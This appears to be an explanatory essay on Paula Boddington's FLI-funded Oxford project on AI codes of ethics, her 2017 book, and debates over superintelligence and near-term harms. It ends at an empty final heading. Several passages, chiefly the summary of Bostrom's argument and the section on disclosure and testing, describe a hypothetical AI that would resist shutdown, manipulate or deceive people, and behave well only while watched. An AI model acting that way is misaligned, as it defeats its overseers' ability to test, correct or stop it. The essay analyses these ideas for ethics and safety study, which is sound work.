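# Paula Boddington on superintelligence, long-term AI risk and the Future of Life Institute's agenda

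## The Oxford project and the agenda that funded it

Paula Boddington is a British moral philosopher who worked for years on the ethics of medicine, genetics and genomics before turning to artificial intelligence. From 2015 she worked in Oxford University's computer science department on a project about codes of ethics for AI researchers. Its main product was her 124-page book, *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, funded the project. Many people around FLI worried that machines might one day outthink humanity. Boddington wrote mainly about professional duties, institutions and moral reasoning, and she distrusted much of the excitement about AI, whether hopeful or fearful.

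Superintelligence means a possible AI that would far exceed human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. The technological singularity is a supposed point after which AI develops beyond human prediction or control. People who expect either one usually worry about the control problem, the difficulty of keeping an AI system doing what people intend as it becomes more capable and autonomous. A milder form of this problem arises with much simpler software, particularly when it is a black box, meaning that even its makers cannot explain how it turns input into output. Long-term concerns are about AI more advanced than anything that existed in 2017, and include loss of human control and extinction. Near-term concerns are about AI already in use or close to it, and include bias, opacity, safety and lost jobs.

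A code of professional ethics states in writing the duties that a profession's members owe to clients and the public, and is usually backed by an institution that can discipline members who break it. Boddington argues that professions need codes because their members know and control things that clients and the public do not, an advantage she calls the expertise gradient.

### The grant programme

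In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The entrepreneur Elon Musk responded by committing $10 million, and FLI named the first grant winners that summer. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million for up to three years of research. The money came from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. FLI kept back another $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising.

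These were large sums for the field at the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were two of the few organizations then working on risks from advanced AI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put their annual budgets at about $1 million each, so Musk's gift could have funded both for about five years.

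FLI spent the money on both near-term and long-term concerns. It recommended $1.5 million for a strategic research centre under Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, and backed a MIRI project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. It also backed Manuela Veloso's work on robots that explain their decisions, a Stanford study of AI's economic effects, and research on human control of weapons.

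The grant for a code of research ethics went to Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist and the head of Boddington's department. *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge* (Kumar, 2016) gives the recommended amount as $125,000. That is a little under 2 per cent of the first round and less than the average of roughly $190,000 per team. The third member of the group was Peter Millican, a philosopher at Hertford College, Oxford.

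### Why start before the danger is near?

Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, gave a short version of the long-term case the year before FLI made its grants. He argued that if a superintelligence were capable enough to achieve its final goal completely, most of its possible goals would lead to the destruction of humanity, even without malice, because they bring sub-goals incompatible with human survival. His example is an agent whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It would have a reason to eliminate people, because they might switch it off and so reduce the number of paperclips, and it might also have a use for the atoms in their bodies.

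Bostrom argued that people might not be able to switch off a superintelligent agent first, because it would anticipate the attempt and take precautions. He argued that it also would not need a body, since it might manipulate humans into acting for it or into giving it the means to build what it needed.

Bostrom claimed much less about timing. In a survey of AI experts he helped run, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century, and Bostrom stressed that it could come much sooner or much later. He thought it pointless to ask whether people should stop building AI, because too many fields had strong incentives to keep making small advances. He compared humanity to a school bus full of squabbling children, speeding down a mountain road with no one driving.

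These premises support early work even if the danger is decades away. The first superintelligence has to have the right goal, nobody yet knows how to give it one, and estimates of when it will arrive span a very wide range. Anyone who waits for clear signs of danger is therefore betting that the problem can be solved in the time left after they appear.

However, engineers do not choose goals at random, so even if most possible goals would be fatal, that is weak evidence about the systems people will actually build. Bostrom also needs to claim that the goals designers build in will differ from the ones they intended by enough to matter. In the interview he supported this only briefly, saying researchers had found that several superficially plausible approaches would not work. Nate Soares of MIRI made the same point at a workshop the Oxford project ran in 2016. He argued in the University of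 Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York* that a machine clever enough to understand what its designers meant would not necessarily act on it.

FLI's reasons were more general. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of FLI, compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where acceleration comes first but somebody has to think about steering once the rocket picks up speed. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, tried to distance the programme from killer-robot films, saying that the *Terminator* scenario distracted people from the real issues of future AI. Some of the grants also had a justification that did not depend on superintelligence. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society, proposed to study how a system can act cautiously in situations its designers never anticipated, an ability that is useful in current systems and presumably more useful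 in stronger ones.

One of the 37 teams studied the question of timing. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought superintelligent systems were probably many years off and would not share the architectures of 2015, which might favour building up the field's long-term capacity over solving specific problems. He also saw reasons to work on nearer problems, because people are better at answering questions close at hand, and long-term work can draw on extra researchers later, whereas near-term work has to happen now or not at all. To its credit, FLI was therefore funding research into whether, and how far, its long-term emphasis was right. The general case for starting early did not settle how much of any one project should go to superintelligence.

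### What the grant proposed and what the project produced

The Oxford group proposed to lay "a solid basis" for a code of AI research ethics by learning from medicine, where explicit attention to ethics is a routine part of planning research. The abstract, which Kumar reproduces, names three areas for study: AI in medicine and biomedical technology, autonomous vehicles, and automated trading agents. The group also planned to examine whether a well-designed code could "anticipate, and potentially ameliorate" dangers from later work on superintelligence. This last aim was modest, since the group could have met it by giving reasons why a code could not do so.

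In the project summary, the aim was to start developing a code, but by the following summer Boddington was describing it more narrowly. In *The Distinctiveness of AI Ethics, and Implications for Ethical Codes*, Boddington (2016) told a workshop audience that the purpose was "not to produce a code of ethics as such" but to clarify the difficulties of producing one. She listed seven, starting with hype. Others included uncertainty about the future of the technology and the possibility that AI researchers might not understand or control their own products.

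The project gave superintelligence the most attention at that workshop, held in New York on 9 July 2016. Four of the five afternoon talks on the programme in University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* dealt with superintelligence or the singularity. Toby Walsh's talk was titled "The Singularity May Never Be Near". Soares spoke on how a smarter-than-human system might learn what to value. Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy considered people who might build a dangerous AI on purpose. Wolfhart Totschnig thought that the usual framing of superintelligence as a technical problem of control was probably a mistake and might even help to bring on the feared catastrophe. He thought the problem was more likely to be political, one of peaceful coexistence between intelligent agents who can harm each other. A month earlier, the group had held a day of discussion in Oxford with guests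 including people from Bostrom's institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to University of Oxford's *Events and News*.

FLI's grant page announced a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* on the law and autonomous vehicles, the ethics of automated trading, and superintelligence. The published issue has four papers, none of them mainly about superintelligence. In the editorial, in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge do call the question of human control over machines "critical", and they report a suggestion by Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan that trading agents could serve as a test case for more general control problems.

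In the paper closest to the subject, Mario Verdicchio and Deborah Johnson argued that people who fear future disasters overlook the part humans would have to play in them, and credit a superintelligence with almost magical powers to act without human cooperation. This criticism applies only partly to Bostrom. He did give humans a part, since his superintelligence gets its way by manipulating people, but he did not show in his interview that manipulation on that scale would succeed. The editors took no side on the disaster scenarios, but observed that some public worries about AI, such as those about unjust decisions by algorithms, seemed well-founded and did not rest on an exaggerated idea of machine autonomy.

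The University of Oxford group gave superintelligence one short page on the project's website. The page defines the singularity, mentions the fear that humanity might lose control forever, and notes debate over whether this will happen and whether anyone could prevent it. It also reports the opposing view that such worries distract from existing problems. For further reading, it refers readers to Murray Shanahan's book *The Technological Singularity*, which Boddington had recommended as an introduction.

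*Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington* (Davey, 2017), FLI's own interview with her, does not mention superintelligence. It covers the three near-term areas, the black box problem, and an algorithm that American courts used to predict reoffending, which wrongly marked black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Boddington's main recommendation there is that researchers who cannot guarantee control of a system should at least tell people how much they know, how much they don't, and what the risks are. The interviewer helped choose the topics, so the omission is weak evidence about Boddington's own priorities.

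The book is better evidence, and in it Boddington mentions superintelligence only in scattered passages. In the first chapter she says that people dispute when superintelligence will arrive, "if ever", and that many consider it inevitable. A little later she asks how to weigh distant and uncertain developments against more immediate issues, which is almost exactly Cotton-Barratt's question, but she does not try to answer it. In the third chapter she mentions a malevolent superintelligence as an example of hype. She comes closest to what the grant proposed to explore in the fifth, where she considers what happens to professional codes when the professionals may not control what they make, and remarks that we might not have "any earthly clue" what a superintelligence was up to. In the last chapter she comments on one of the five long-term items among the Asilomar AI Principles, a list that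 FLI drew up with conference participants in 2017.

The project did address superintelligence, mostly by giving other people a platform to argue about it, and readers have to piece together Boddington's own answer to the grant's question from her chapter on professional control. The project also covered the near-term areas unevenly. The book uses medical examples throughout and has a short section on autonomous vehicles, but Wellman and Rajan did the detailed work on trading agents.

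Boddington explained the gaps by saying that a book of this length was bound to miss important issues and that she wanted to join a fast-moving debate in time. She did not apply this explanation to superintelligence in particular. She spent much of the book on basic questions in ethics because she had noticed that disagreements about AI often depended on such questions, which nobody had spelled out.

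The book is not about the singularity, as Lofthouse (2018) says in *Rage For and Against the Machine*, an interview for Oxford alumni. A few paragraphs earlier, however, Lofthouse places the riddle of the singularity "at the heart" of the book.

### Two forewords

Wooldridge and Millican each wrote a foreword, and neither presents the book as a response to existential risk. Wooldridge begins with AI's history of booms and disappointments. He grants that recent progress in machine learning is impressive, but says it has also produced "massive media hype" and led some well-respected pundits to voice fears. He writes that, whether or not intelligent machines are on the way, recent advances will probably bring serious challenges in employment, privacy, healthcare and autonomous weapons, and scientists and policymakers have to be ready for them.

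Millican is sharper, and finds much of what people have said about the ethics of AI, including most of what the media picked up, "philosophically simplistic and crude". He sees no reason to expect special moral insight from high-profile entrepreneurs or AI pioneers, any more than we look to arms manufacturers for the ethics of war. He is more doubtful still when the speakers have economic motives or are "futuristic enthusiasts whose interests are highly untypical". He names nobody, but it is odd to find this criticism a few pages before a preface that lists Elon Musk among the donors.

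Millican argues that we should defer even less to company bosses and technical researchers on the ethics of future AI, because the machines in question go well beyond what anybody can currently foresee. Our understanding should therefore come far more from ethics and philosophy than from current technical details. This is persuasive for a question such as what would count as a benefit to humanity, but much less so for the control problem. Whether a system will resist shutdown, or will end up with the goal its designers intended, is largely a question about how machines work, and moral philosophers have no advantage in answering it. The complaint about entrepreneurs and enthusiasts also does not refute Bostrom's argument, which came from a philosopher at Millican's own university and has premises that anyone can examine regardless of who proposed them.

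## Hype, distraction and visions of a transformed humanity

Wooldridge and Millican complain about hype in their forewords, and Boddington analyses it. She uses the word to mean exaggeration of what a technology can do, or of the good or harm it will bring. She expects it wherever people talk of rapid change and there is money to be made. She notes that people describing synthetic biology alternate between calling the field new, typically to attract investors, and saying that humans have done the same sort of thing for millennia, which makes special regulation look unnecessary.

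### What hype does to moral thinking

Exaggerated talk about the future can draw attention away from present harms. Boddington says the idea of a malevolent superintelligence, for example, could distract people from how AI affects everyday life now. The example is odd because Bostrom's argument doesn't require malevolence, and her only evidence for the distraction is a citation.

Her story about camel racing is much better. Very young boys used to ride racing camels in several Gulf states. Many were taken from Bangladesh, Pakistan and Sudan and kept hungry so that they stayed light. Small robots then replaced many of the boys, and technology magazines celebrated. Boddington read further and found that one organisation believed 3,000 of the boys had vanished, and that nobody could be sure the practice had ended. The robots that drew attention away from the boys were already in use, so discussing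 present technology instead of future technology would not have prevented the distraction.

The robots also illustrate her worry that enthusiasm for AI makes it look like the cure for every problem, including the problems AI causes. She calls this "artificialintelligenciation", by analogy with medicalisation, the habit of treating something like low mood purely as a medical matter and so overlooking its causes. The warning is useful against a reflex, but some technical problems, such as a system that engineers cannot reliably switch off, do have technical solutions and cannot be fixed by public consultation.

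Panic about AI can also lead people to give one value too much weight at the expense of the rest. Concern for privacy, for example, may make valuable research difficult or even impossible. The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines refuses military money and will not work with civilian institutions if the military sponsored 15 per cent or more of their projects over the past five years. Boddington takes no side on this policy, but points out that it excludes researchers who cannot find other funds. Hype also tempts organisations to care more about looking ethical than about being ethical.

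She later told Lofthouse that the fear of runaway machines was an old idea about losing one's sense of balance, like King Midas turning everything he touched into gold. The paperclip maximizer pursues one value regardless of the others, which is the same fault she finds in overzealous ethics. She therefore had more in common with Bostrom than her remark about malevolence suggests.

Boddington writes that AI may change humanity fundamentally, which makes it all the more important to examine such claims closely. She also writes that the uncertainty of the field makes it hard to separate hype from realism. This limits her account, because calling a forecast exaggerated requires some estimate of the truth, and she gives neither an estimate nor a test.

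She came closer to a remedy in *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence Books*, a December 2017 interview with Warburton that the website Five Books updated in 2023. She complained that some people announce that robots will enslave us by 2035 while others say there is nothing to see, and the public has no way of knowing who is right. She recommended Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* because it explains what building an artificial mind would involve, starting with how one might model a mouse's brain. Shanahan also distinguishes copying a brain's workings in another medium from achieving the same abilities by quite different means, so readers can at least ask forecasters which route they have in mind.

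### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Boddington took the distraction claim from *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a short article in *Nature* by the researcher Kate Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo. It appeared in October 2016, the week the White House published a report on AI's future. Crawford and Calo argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems in use. Hospitals and courts already relied on such systems, but there were no agreed methods for assessing their lasting effects on people.

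Boing Boing's *AI's blind spot* (2016) quotes Crawford and Calo's most telling example, a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it instructed doctors to send home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared among the training records of people who had needed further care. The program had learned accurately from its records, and anyone who studied only the program could have missed the fault. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers from several disciplines to examine the hospital guidelines and insurance policies behind such records. This work seems dull compared with the end of the world, and if time and money are limited, a project on superintelligence may well displace it.

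The example shows that present harms need attention, but not that fear of the future diverted attention from them. The philosopher Huw Price replied to a later version of the claim, a 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, roughly one in ten million, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Anyone who dismisses the danger therefore has to be almost certain that it is unreal, and a modest case is enough to justify raising it. He also asks why we should not care about both kinds of risk, since regulators will have to deal with both.

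An obvious objection is that people could then get attention just by naming a large enough catastrophe. Price accepts this in general but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent. That is enough to justify serious work on the problem, but it does not settle how much work is justified or whether other people lose out as a result.

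The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who mostly sympathises with people worried about extinction, treats this last question as empirical. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) points out that attention to one field can reduce attention to a neighbouring field or increase attention to both. He cites two preliminary studies. Grunewald found that attention to present harms and resources for addressing them grew substantially after the publicity about extinction in spring 2023, although many other things changed that year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had read about long-term dangers became more willing to support work on present ones.

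The largest test so far comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Two experiments included only Americans, and the third included equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

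People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The one worrying result was in the second experiment, where readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

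This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias and lost jobs. A response on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because on the main measures participants rated each risk separately and could express concern about one without giving up concern about another. Crawford and Calo were also writing about researchers, who, unlike survey participants, have to divide limited working hours. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones.

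The risk of extinction may not hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation by November 2025, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. So campaigners who want the public to care about present harms have little reason to fear that warnings of extinction will draw attention away. It is much less clear whether the same is true of grants and researchers' time, and Crawford and Calo may still be right about those.

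The division into near-term and long-term has become awkward. Häggström proposed dropping it in 2024 because many leading experts thought the decisive breakthrough might come within the decade. Boddington told Warburton in 2023 that the issues had not really changed since her book on codes of ethics. She said concern had boomed around 2015 and again after ChatGPT, and each time people treated it as completely new. That is fair about bias and surveillance but less so about loss of control, because expected timelines had shortened considerably. Häggström notes that estimates of when the breakthrough would come still tended to run to decades in 2021 but were often below ten years by 2024. He gives special weight to the point at which AI can do AI research as well as people, because development might then become orders of magnitude faster.

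### Intelligence and the next step in evolution

Boddington thinks that many grand visions of AI rest on too high an opinion of intelligence. Her main example is a 2014 newspaper article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. She objects to its claim, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence". She criticises the article even though Tegmark led the body that paid for her work.

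Boddington points out that this may mean only that intelligence played some part in every good thing in civilised life, which is hard to dispute. But it also invites readers to think that intelligence designed everything of value and that luck contributed nothing. People who believe that are likely to overrate their ability to control what they make. She adds that sociability, pair-bonding and religion are also serious candidates for explaining why humans have done so well.

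The sentence was deliberate. Hawking (2016), in *LCFI Launch*, said much the same at the opening of a Cambridge research centre, giving fire, farming and cosmology as examples. But he had just described history as mostly "the history of stupidity", so he is unlikely to have thought that intelligence always prevailed.

Boddington also leaves out the article's warning. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* reports the four authors' view that the arrival of such AI could be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. This warning requires only that a machine could become capable enough to get its way against human opposition, not that all of civilisation is the product of intelligence. Even if people owe their success to social skills, the danger remains, because a rogue AI would, in Häggström's view,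 use those same skills to persuade and deceive people into acting for it. Her criticism weakens the article's promise of unlimited benefit much more than its warning.

Boddington's criticism of the inventor Ray Kurzweil is stronger. He called freeing the mind from its physical limits "the necessary next step in evolution", an idea typical of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits with technology. Boddington replies that evolution has no destination; species that fail to adapt simply die out. Kurzweil writes as though Nature had made a start on us and now wanted us to take over from "her own amateurish hands". He could drop the evolutionary language and argue that freeing the mind would be good, but then he would have to explain why without appealing to evolution.

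Boddington also argues that the idea of progress through intelligence alone overlooks much of human nature. Human infants are born helpless, so large brains could not have evolved without empathy and a society able to care for children. Much of our brainpower also goes into dealing with one another. She quotes Aristotle's remark that humans live together by sharing conversation and thought, whereas grazing animals merely share a pasture. An ethics for AI that imagines people as isolated reasoners will therefore miss much of what AI might damage.

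More recent critics are harsher. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, connects talk of the singularity with religious longing, charlatanism and the interests of the technology industry, and objects that software built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom treats domination as a means to some other end, so this objection does not answer his argument. Boddington's milder criticism holds up better, partly because she allows that the people she criticises might be right.

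### The end of work and the uploaded mind

Boddington thinks predictions that machines will free everyone from work are too simple. A job can provide company, routine, an identity, a chance of advancement and a reason to leave the house, and there is good evidence that work benefits health, especially when it carries some responsibility. If machines also take over creative work, she says, people will ask why they are here. She contrasts this with the fear of extinction, because people fighting for their lives rarely ask what life is for.

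To show how badly things might go, Boddington sketches a science-fiction tale in which AI puts accountants, legal researchers and teachers out of work. Angry men drive women back into the home, crime rises among people who live on a state income with no hope of advancement, and drug companies grow rich treating "robot dysphoria disorder". She says the tale extrapolates from known features of human psychology, but it relies on many doubtful steps, and a critic of hype could reasonably object to it. In its defence, she told Warburton that there are no facts yet about such futures and people need to imagine how they would feel in them. This defence is sensible, and it also applies to Bostrom's paperclip scenario.

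In the same interview, she gives a more hopeful answer to her question about leisure. She says teenagers have a reason to play mediocre riffs in a garage even if a machine can play better, because they want to play. If she is right, people can be outdone by machines and still have meaningful lives, and the greater danger in losing work may be the loss of income, status and company.

She argues that some outcomes flip between wonderful and catastrophic like a Necker cube, the line drawing of a box that seems to switch orientation. Mass unemployment might be liberation or ruin. Uploading a mind into a computer might be eternal life, or what the Cybermen do to their terrified victims in *Doctor Who*. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid the hard questions of ethics by programming machines only to prevent disasters, because people first have to agree on what a disaster is. Nearly everyone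 would call human extinction a catastrophe, but she told Warburton in 2023 that some people in AI are not much bothered if machines replace us, because they think the result might contain more value.

### Handing moral judgement to machines

Boddington thinks that if people cannot agree on their goals, asking a sufficiently clever machine to work them out would not solve the problem. The machine would need some basis for its answer, such as an account of our true nature, and philosophers dispute whether we have one and whether anyone could discover it by observation. Even if the machine succeeded, people would still have to judge its answer for themselves, since nobody should accept that wife-beating is ethical just because an app says so.

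She also objects to outsourcing moral decisions even when the machine gets them right. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could in principle allow it. On Kant's view, or in virtue ethics, a person must do the right thing for the right reasons, and obeying a machine is not one of them. She recalls the Nuremberg trials, where defendants pleaded they were only following orders, and concludes that moral responsibility is inalienable.

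Boddington's case against obeying machines is strong, but her case against learning from them is much weaker. Checking a machine's moral advice against our own judgement can protect us from its errors, but it can also keep us from correcting our own. If an app had told a slave-owner in 1750 that slavery was wrong, he would have concluded that the app was faulty. Nuremberg shows that people remain responsible when they follow somebody else's judgement, but not that they should never rely on it. Boddington herself believes that ethics develops through dialogue, and she told Warburton that a moral agent must be able to explain and justify what it does. A machine that gave the slave-owner reasons he could examine would be contributing to his judgement.

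In the 2023 update she recommended Russell's book *Human Compatible*, although she rejects many of its philosophical assumptions. Five Books' *Books by Paula Boddington* lists it alongside Shanahan's book and Crawford's *Atlas of AI*. Russell wants machines to keep checking what people want and never assume they know. Designed this way, the enchanted broom in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* would have asked whether to fetch more water. Boddington thinks this is generally a good approach, and it fits her view that a machine should not settle our goals for us.

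She doubts, however, that a machine could learn what people want by watching them. Someone who reaches for another doughnut may wish, on reflection, that they did not want it. She also denies that value comes only from preferences, so even a machine that knew our preferences perfectly might miss what matters. She says that her book *AI Ethics: A Textbook* (2023) connects this difficulty with the older failings of behaviourism, the attempt to understand minds through behaviour alone. She shares Russell's aim, saying "I'm on the side of humans", but disagrees with his method.

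## Whether a code of ethics can cover AI that its makers may not control

Boddington answers the grant's question about codes and superintelligence mostly in chapters four and five of her book. She argues that professional codes work because professionals understand and control what they make, and that this is less and less true of AI developers. She still thinks codes for AI are worth writing, but expects them to be much harder to write and enforce than codes for doctors or engineers.

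### What a professional code takes for granted

A patient usually cannot judge whether a surgeon is competent, and has to trust the surgeon to be honest about the risks. In *Codes of Professional Ethics* (2017), the fourth chapter of her book, Boddington derives the usual contents of a code from this gap in expertise. Professionals promise to work only within their competence, keep their skills up to date and disclose risks fully. They must also be able to explain what they did and why.

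These promises assume that members understand their work well enough to explain it, and control it well enough to guard against unforeseen harm. They also assume what Boddington calls "relative stasis", meaning that knowledge can grow, but not so quickly that a profession can no longer understand or control its own field.

Somebody also has to enforce the code. In some professions, people who lose their membership of the professional body can no longer practise, and most professionals have an income and a reputation to protect. Outsiders can add pressure. For example, medical journals agreed not to publish clinical trials that weren't publicly registered before they started, which made it harder for drug companies to hide bad results.

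Boddington thinks a code is only as good as the institution behind it. Her main example is the guidelines on medical experiments that the German interior minister issued in 1931, which required informed consent, with written records, and prohibited experiments on the dying. Within a few years, doctors who knew these guidelines were taking part in some of the worst medical atrocities in history, and better drafting would not have stopped them.

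### Where AI breaks the pattern

Boddington contrasts AI with medicine, where doctors also often do not fully understand how a treatment works. She argues that medical knowledge steadily increases and fairly robust regulation protects patients in the meantime, whereas an AI system might make decisions that nobody can explain even in principle. She admits that experts disagree about whether programmers could make such systems explain their decisions. With a superintelligence, people might not even know what the system's aims are.

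As developers lose control of their products, some of them are gaining power over other people, because a few companies and individuals hold much of the money, technical capacity and personal data. Boddington calls this combination of growing power and weakening control "the very reverse of what we would hope for". The public becomes more dependent on professionals who are less able to promise that their work is safe.

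Enforcement is also weak, because many developers belong to no professional body and need no licence. Membership of the IEEE, an engineers' organisation with more than 400,000 members when Boddington wrote, was voluntary. She imagines a self-taught programmer building something powerful in their mother's basement, and suggests that a reckless well-wisher "with a Messiah complex" might be worse than an evil maniac. Consensus is also hard to reach, because some people in the field fear the singularity while others are trying to bring it about.

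Rob Reich of Stanford makes a similar comparison with medicine in a piece published by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Someone who invents a drug in a garage cannot simply try it on the neighbours, but someone developing an AI model can train it as they please and share it with anyone. Reich concludes that companies' own codes achieve little unless they become norms for the whole field, because bad practice can continue elsewhere.

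Ordinary codes cover how professionals behave and how their products affect people. Boddington argues that a code for AI must also cover how the machines behave, since an autonomous system may do things its makers neither chose nor understand. She does not draft any such clauses, but they would have to be duties for people, because no professional body can discipline a machine. Makers might have to test a system's behaviour before releasing it, monitor it afterwards and keep a way to stop it.

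Boddington does not think human supervision would be enough, because supervisors need supervising too. She cites social psychology research showing that people behave worse on the night shift, when senior staff are away. She is more hopeful about adaptive licensing, in which regulators let patients have a new drug earlier than usual and monitor its effects closely in real time, and she suggests it might suit some forms of AI. It would suit a system whose faults appear early and whose makers can withdraw it, but it would be poorly suited to a superintelligence, which its makers might not be able to withdraw once they found it was dangerous.

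### One duty in three cases

Professionals ordinarily have a duty to know the risks of their work and disclose them. The following examples from Boddington, which she does not compare herself, show what happens to this duty as control over AI weakens.

In her interview with Davey, Boddington gives the example of an engineer whose building collapses. The engineer cannot plead ignorance, because engineers have a duty to work out mathematically beforehand that a building will stand, and not knowing the risk is itself a breach of that duty.

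The second case is the algorithm that American courts used to predict reoffending. Eric Loomis argued that its use in his sentencing in Wisconsin violated his right to due process. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016, and the US Supreme Court later declined to hear the case after taking the unusual step of asking for the government's views. Boddington welcomes this level of scrutiny and treats the case as a warning about opaque systems. But the algorithm was opaque to the court largely because the company that made it kept its workings secret, so the case better illustrates a company refusing to explain its system than a system nobody can explain. Journalists found the algorithm's racial disparity without seeing inside it, by comparing its predictions with what defendants went on to do. Developers who cannot explain a system can therefore still test it and publish its error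 rates.

Testing might also fail with a superintelligence. If Bostrom is right that such a system would anticipate attempts to switch it off, it might behave well for as long as people were testing it. Its makers could then honestly disclose only that they did not know what it would do. This would be of little use to the public, who could not opt out of living alongside a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an experimental drug after hearing its risks.

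The duty to disclose is therefore not enough in the third case, but a code could impose a stricter one. Engineers may not put up a building unless they can show that it will stand. Developers who might be unable to control a finished system can still decide whether to build and release it, so a code could likewise forbid them to go ahead without good evidence of control. Boddington does not draw this conclusion. In her 2017 article *Rocky ethical territory to traverse to reach AI code*, she says that regulation should enable beneficial research and should not be about "banning" things. Her argument shows that a code cannot ensure a superintelligence behaves well once it exists, but a code could still be useful before then if somebody could enforce it.

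### Codes written before the danger

The best precedent for acting early is the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Leading molecular biologists agreed on precautions there before anyone was known to have been harmed. They let most experiments go ahead but required stricter containment for the riskier ones. In Britain, a public research council produced the Principles of Robotics in 2011, partly to avoid a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

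Waiting for a disaster can also produce bad rules. Boddington's example is thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The response made research on pregnant women harder, and it kept the drug even from patients who had little or no chance of becoming pregnant. If the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to write the rules.

However, the recombinant DNA precedent is only partly reassuring. The biologists could rely on sealed laboratories and on weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that similar containment would hold a superintelligence. Boddington also thinks that prominent scientists bring expertise to writing the rules, but that other people have different interests and deserve a say. The robotics principles raise a different worry, that a body trying to avoid a backlash may be satisfied once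 the public has calmed down.

### How a code can do harm

Boddington says that codes of ethics can make matters worse. They may calm the public without changing what people were worried about, and they may also calm the professionals. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. Milgram found that those who voiced moral doubts could go on thinking of themselves as good people, which made it easier for them to continue. A company that signs a solemn statement about the dangers of AI could find it easier to carry on as before for the same reason.

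A code can also shift responsibility. If a company appoints a "Chief Values Officer", other employees may decide that ethics is no longer their job, although Boddington sees good reasons to make named people responsible for particular issues. According to the University of Oxford project's website, people may also do only what a code literally requires, or shop around for a lenient ethics board. Doing only what is required is particularly dangerous in safety work, because a developer who has passed every required test may stop looking for faults that the tests don't cover.

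Boddington worries that people may accept, in small steps, a change they would have rejected if somebody had proposed it all at once. Milgram's participants reached the highest shocks in the same way. She recalls that in the late 1980s the consensus in Britain was that letting parents choose an embryo's sex for social reasons should not even be considered, yet regulators later did consider it. She doesn't say whether this was progress.

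A code may also restrain careful people while others press on. Boddington illustrates this with a children's book about Jezebel, a perfectly behaved girl who will not break the school rule against running and so fails to escape a crocodile. In her 2017 article, Boddington says that ill-judged attempts to slow AI development could hamper attempts to combat bad actors. She mentions OpenAI, which originally planned to make its technology freely available partly as a defence against a malevolent superintelligence, and notes that others reject the premise.

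This argument is good when the danger is misuse, because defenders may need tools as powerful as the attackers'. It is much weaker when the danger is loss of control, because having the most careful developer build a superintelligence first helps little if nobody knows how to control it. The argument would then support more research on control and an agreement that also binds reckless developers.

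Boddington's warnings also conflict with each other. A rule firm enough to resist gradual erosion may be too firm for Jezebel to break when the crocodile arrives. Boddington gives no general way to choose between the two dangers. For loss of control, a firm rule seems better, since a needless delay is usually easier to put right than an escaped system.

### What she recommends

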